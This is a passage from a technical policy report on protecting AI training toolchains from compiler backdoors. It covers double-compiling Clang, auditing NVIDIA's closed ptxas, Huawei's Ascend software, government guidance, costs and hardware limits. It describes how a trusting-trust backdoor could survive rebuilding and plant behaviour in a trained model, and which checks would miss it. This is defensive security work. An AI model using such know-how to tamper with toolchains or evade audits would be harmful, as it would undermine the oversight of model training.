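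The dispute concerned functions in the chip, not the compiler, but a state suspicious of ptxas would face the same problem. A statement from NVIDIA can't prove that ptxas has no backdoor, and the state can't easily prove otherwise without the source code. The episode also shows that a government may distrust a closed product because of what the supplier's own government wants, whatever the supplier intends.

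A buyer should therefore plan to check everything down to PTX on its own. For the last step, from PTX to machine code, it can negotiate a supervised build of ptxas, develop an open assembler, or buy AMD chips, whose whole compiler it can rebuild. Without one of these, it can test NVIDIA's machine code but cannot rule out a well-hidden change.

### A state that builds its own accelerators

China is also the clearest example of a state with its own accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and compilers, through Huawei's Ascend line. Its government can presumably get the source code of every component from Huawei, while outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes.

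In 2025, Huawei announced that it would open-source the ready-made kernels in CANN, its software for Ascend chips, by late September and several core components in December. Tech-Now's *Huawei's Open-Source AI Push at Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei would open only the interfaces of the compiler and its virtual instruction set, but would fully open-source the other software. GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* reported in February 2026 that the opening was complete.

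By August 2026, Huawei had also released AscendNPU IR, the intermediate representation on which its BiSheng compiler is built, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. An open intermediate representation is useful to an auditor, but these announcements do not establish that an outsider could rebuild from source the program that produces the machine code.

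Making its own accelerators does not free a state from foreign compilers. Huawei's AscendNPU IR uses MLIR, which is part of LLVM, and Huawei needs a CPU compiler such as Clang or GCC to build it. A backdoor in that compiler could spread to Huawei's own compiler. Engineers also use compiled software to design chips. Such a state can in principle check its whole toolchain, but it has to start with the same CPU compilers as everyone else, and fewer outsiders will look for faults in its own code.

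### What governments and their advisers have asked for

The official guidance closest to diverse double-compiling (DDC) is *Securing the Software Supply Chain*, a guide for software developers published in September 2022 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (CISA, 2022). It recommends reproducible builds as an advanced measure. It also recommends hermetic builds, in which developers declare every input in advance and cut off network access while the build runs, and says developers should have a way to compare binaries from two or more separate, protected environments.

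Such a comparison would catch an attack like SUNSPOT, but not a trusting-trust attack if both environments used the same compromised compiler. Requiring builds to start from different compilers, and to compile the compiler twice, would catch that attack too. But the guide only makes recommendations, and the practitioners surveyed in Rust Foundation's *SLSA++ A Survey of Software Supply Chain Security Practices and Beliefs* rated hermetic and reproducible builds among the more difficult practices.

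Advice on protecting AI models has concentrated on theft. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined five levels of security. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for that level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

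Their draft allows only tested and cryptographically signed code, including compiled kernels, on the accelerators that hold protected models. This would rule out ordinary just-in-time compilation on them, because a newly generated kernel would have no signature. Developers would have to compile their kernels in advance, which would give an auditor a good opportunity to check them. But the compiler could still have mistranslated a signed kernel, because a signature shows only who approved it.

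This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and none of the controls it adds requires reproducible builds or a second compiler. Thiergart and colleagues do apply similar reasoning to network encryption, requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the data. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* suggests that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could require compartmentalised supply chains, government support and years of preparation.

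Russia's national standard for safe C and C++ compilers, GOST R 71206-2024, deals with a danger that exists even without a backdoor. A compiler may delete a programmer's safety check because the language's rules let it assume that certain errors never happen. In *Developing a Clang-Based Safe Compiler*, Dunaev, Sinkevich and colleagues (2024) modified Clang to meet the standard's three classes of requirements. The strictest class slowed their five test programs by between 21% and 275%. None of the requirements they describe would detect a backdoor in the compiler's own binary.

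The strictest class could interfere with DDC. If a program cannot rearrange its functions in memory each time it starts, the compiler has to arrange them differently in every build, so two untampered builds will not match. Dunaev and colleagues' compiler chooses the order using a number the user can set. An auditor who recorded that number should be able to repeat the build.

Russia has also funded checked versions of machine-learning frameworks. The *Catalogue of technologies* from the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS) reports prototypes of "trusted" TensorFlow and PyTorch. Fedotov (2022), in *SDL в искусственном интеллекте*, describes the institute's method as continuous analysis of the frameworks, by examining the code and running it. This finds programming errors but doesn't test whether a binary matches its source, so "trusted" here seems to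 mean carefully searched for bugs.

European public money has gone more directly to the trusting-trust problem. The Dutch foundation NLnet has used European Commission funds to support GNU Mes, one of the programs in Guix's chain from a 357-byte seed to GCC.

### A programme and its costs

The table lists the steps in rough order of value for effort. The staff figures are estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

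| Step | Staff and time | Machines | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and fix every tool, setting and download | 4 people, 6 months | a few servers | stops many poisoned packages and makes later checks possible |
| Rebuild and double-compile Clang, and check its linker and utilities | 6 people, 1 year | two separate groups of servers | finds self-copying backdoors |
| Compare the PTX from independent builds of Triton and XLA | 6 people, 1 year | the same servers | finds tampering in the open GPU compilers |
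| Prove or test the kernels for a training run | 8 people, 1 year | a small cluster and two makes of GPU | finds wrong kernels, whichever tool caused them |
| Supervise a build of ptxas, if NVIDIA agrees | 4 people, 6 months, plus source review | one isolated computer | shows whether the binary matches its source |
| Otherwise, develop an open assembler | 15 people, 3 years | every GPU generation in use | removes the need for ptxas |

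Fixing the inputs comes first because it guards against a kind of attack that has already happened, as with the fake torchtriton package. Clang comes next because a backdoor there could reach every other tool and survive rebuilding. A clean Clang would also benefit the rest of the government's software. ptxas comes late because the state needs either NVIDIA's agreement or a large project of its own, and because a backdoor there normally cannot copy itself into the next release.

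Checking the kernels needs more people than any other task except developing an open assembler. The earlier rough guess was that a training run uses 400 kernels, and that automatic tools could not handle about 80 of them. If each of those took an expert two weeks, they would take about three and a half person-years in total. The rest of the estimate allows for setting up the tools, testing the machine code and investigating false alarms.

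At an assumed $400,000 per person per year, everything down to the kernel checks would cost about $9 million. A supervised build of ptxas would bring the total to nearly $10 million, not counting the source review. An open assembler would bring it to about $27 million. By comparison, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, expects full-scale data centres at RAND's highest security level to require tens of billions. Nevo also proposes that US agencies improve techniques for auditing source code and binaries, share them with AI companies, and develop better ways to verify software.

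Lost computing time could cost far more than the staff. A training run that used 100,000 GPUs for 90 days at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $432 million. If kernels built with an open assembler slowed the run to between 70% and 92% of its normal speed, as NAK's did on matrix multiplication, it would cost between $38 million and $185 million more.

A state could avoid most of that cost by training with ptxas and repeating one step in every hundred with kernels from the open assembler. At 70% of the speed, the repeated steps would add about $6 million. Comparing the results would probably catch frequent tampering that had a larger effect than rounding, but could easily miss a backdoor activated only by a rare trigger.

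### What rivals can share

Avetisyan (2025), the director of Russia's Institute for System Programming, says PyTorch has 7 million lines of code and TensorFlow has 10 million, and concludes that nobody can manage modern software alone. States that distrust each other can share much of the work because they use the same open-source programs. They can publish build instructions, small compilers written for DDC, proof tools and descriptions of GPU instructions without revealing their models.

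The rivalry between the US and China would make the results more convincing. DDC misses a backdoor only if both compilers lead to the same altered binary, and US and Chinese agencies are unlikely to cooperate on a backdoor. If each country built the same release of Clang from its own seed on its own machines, matching hashes would be better evidence than either country could produce alone.

One country might copy the other's hash without doing the work. To prevent this, each could first publish a hash of its result combined with a secret number, and reveal the result and the number only after the other had published its own hash. A state that found a backdoor might still keep quiet and exploit it, so a rival's silence would not be evidence that a compiler was clean.

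States would have to keep some checks to themselves, especially those of their own kernels. They would also have to repeat the compiler comparisons for every release they adopted, and the kernel checks whenever they changed a kernel, an array size or a type of chip. The first round takes most of the labour, since a team can automate much of the later rounds. But releases come quickly. Triton-Ascend's *Installation guide* lists versions of Huawei's CANN from 30 October 2025, 20 November 2025 and 16 January 2026, though two were release candidates.

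### The price of freezing a checked version

A state could save work by checking one version of the toolchain and using it for years. It would miss later speed improvements and could not compile for new generations of chips. It would also keep the old version's security holes and mistranslations, some of which would become public as developers fixed them in later versions. An attacker could exploit a known hole without needing a backdoor.

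The problem is easier to manage with open-source tools. If a security fix changes twenty lines of LLVM, reviewers can read those lines, rebuild LLVM in both environments and compare the results, probably within days. NVIDIA delivers a fix to ptxas as a whole new binary, and outsiders can't easily tell what else has changed. A state that has negotiated one supervised build should therefore negotiate supervised builds for urgent updates too.

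A reasonable compromise is to freeze the toolchain for one training run at a time. Developers already have a reason to do this, since a new compiler can change how results are rounded. They can try newer versions in experiments while auditors check the next release. Thiergart and colleagues divide their network similarly, allowing only tested and signed code near the protected weights and running less thoroughly reviewed code in confined environments elsewhere. Cutting the training network off from the internet makes some fixes less urgent but does not protect against an insider.

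### What lies beneath the compiler

Even a perfect check of the compilers would leave the state relying on several other things:

- **The driver.** It loads each kernel onto the GPU and could change the machine code on the way. A host state could double-compile NVIDIA's driver, but a buyer has no source code for its closed part.
- **The GPU's firmware.** Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This keeps intruders out, but it also prevents a buyer from installing firmware it has built itself. Malicious firmware could switch off the chip's other protections.
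- **The CPU.** It runs every compiler, proof tool and comparison. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also rely on a protected area of the CPU to isolate their memory and verify code.
- **The circuits.** Somebody who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass all the protections above it.

A state can reduce its dependence on any one of these. It can run DDC on old and new CPUs from different makers, and compare kernel results from different makes of GPU. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend X-ray and electrical tests of critical hardware. These tests can find a substituted or crudely altered part, but a change to a few of a GPU's billions of transistors would be much harder to see. Testing a sample also doesn't show that the other chips are unaltered. Better protections take years to arrive because engineers have to include them in a chip's design long before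 it goes on sale.

A backdoor in a chip would have more trouble recognising a particular model or program than one in a compiler, because the chip processes individual instructions and numbers. It might be more useful for leaking keys or responding to a secret command than for planting a specific behaviour in a model. This is a reason to check the compilers first, but it does not show that the hardware is safe.

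The state would also be trusting its own people. An auditor could leak the list of unchecked kernels or approve a bad binary, so at least two people should repeat and sign each comparison.

### Would an attacker choose an easier route?

The main objection to the programme is that an attacker has simpler options. The RAND table that Nevo reproduces includes stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, unpatched software and armed break-ins. An attacker who only wants to copy a model's weights once has little reason to spend years on a compiler attack. The known attacks on build systems support this objection, since none was a full trusting-trust attack.

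A compiler backdoor, however, can survive a clean-up that would end a simpler attack. An organisation that discovers an intrusion changes its passwords, removes the bad packages and rebuilds its software from source. This would end most of the attacks described earlier, but rebuilding with a compromised compiler would reproduce the backdoor. Simpler attacks can also be short-lived. Enck (2026) dates the malicious build script in xz to February 2024 and its discovery to 28 March.

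An attacker could use a stolen password to replace a compiler binary with a backdoored one, then keep access through the backdoor after the password changes. This combination makes most sense for an attacker who wants to wait. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants backdoors for use in wartime. The backdoors would not hurt the targeted company's profits in peacetime, so the company would have little financial reason to look for them, which is an argument for public funding.

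The reply is weaker against an attacker who can easily break in again, because that attacker does not need a backdoor that survives. Most organisations should therefore deal with passwords, insiders and poisoned packages before they double-compile anything. Double-compiling becomes more worthwhile as those defences improve. For example, a training network with no internet connection still has to import compilers and drivers, so the toolchain becomes one of the few remaining ways in.

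The programme would also help a state if an attacker chose an easier route. After any serious break-in, the state would need to decide which of its binaries it could still use. With a tested chain from a small seed and published hashes to compare against, it could rebuild its open tools on fresh machines without relying on any binary from the compromised network.
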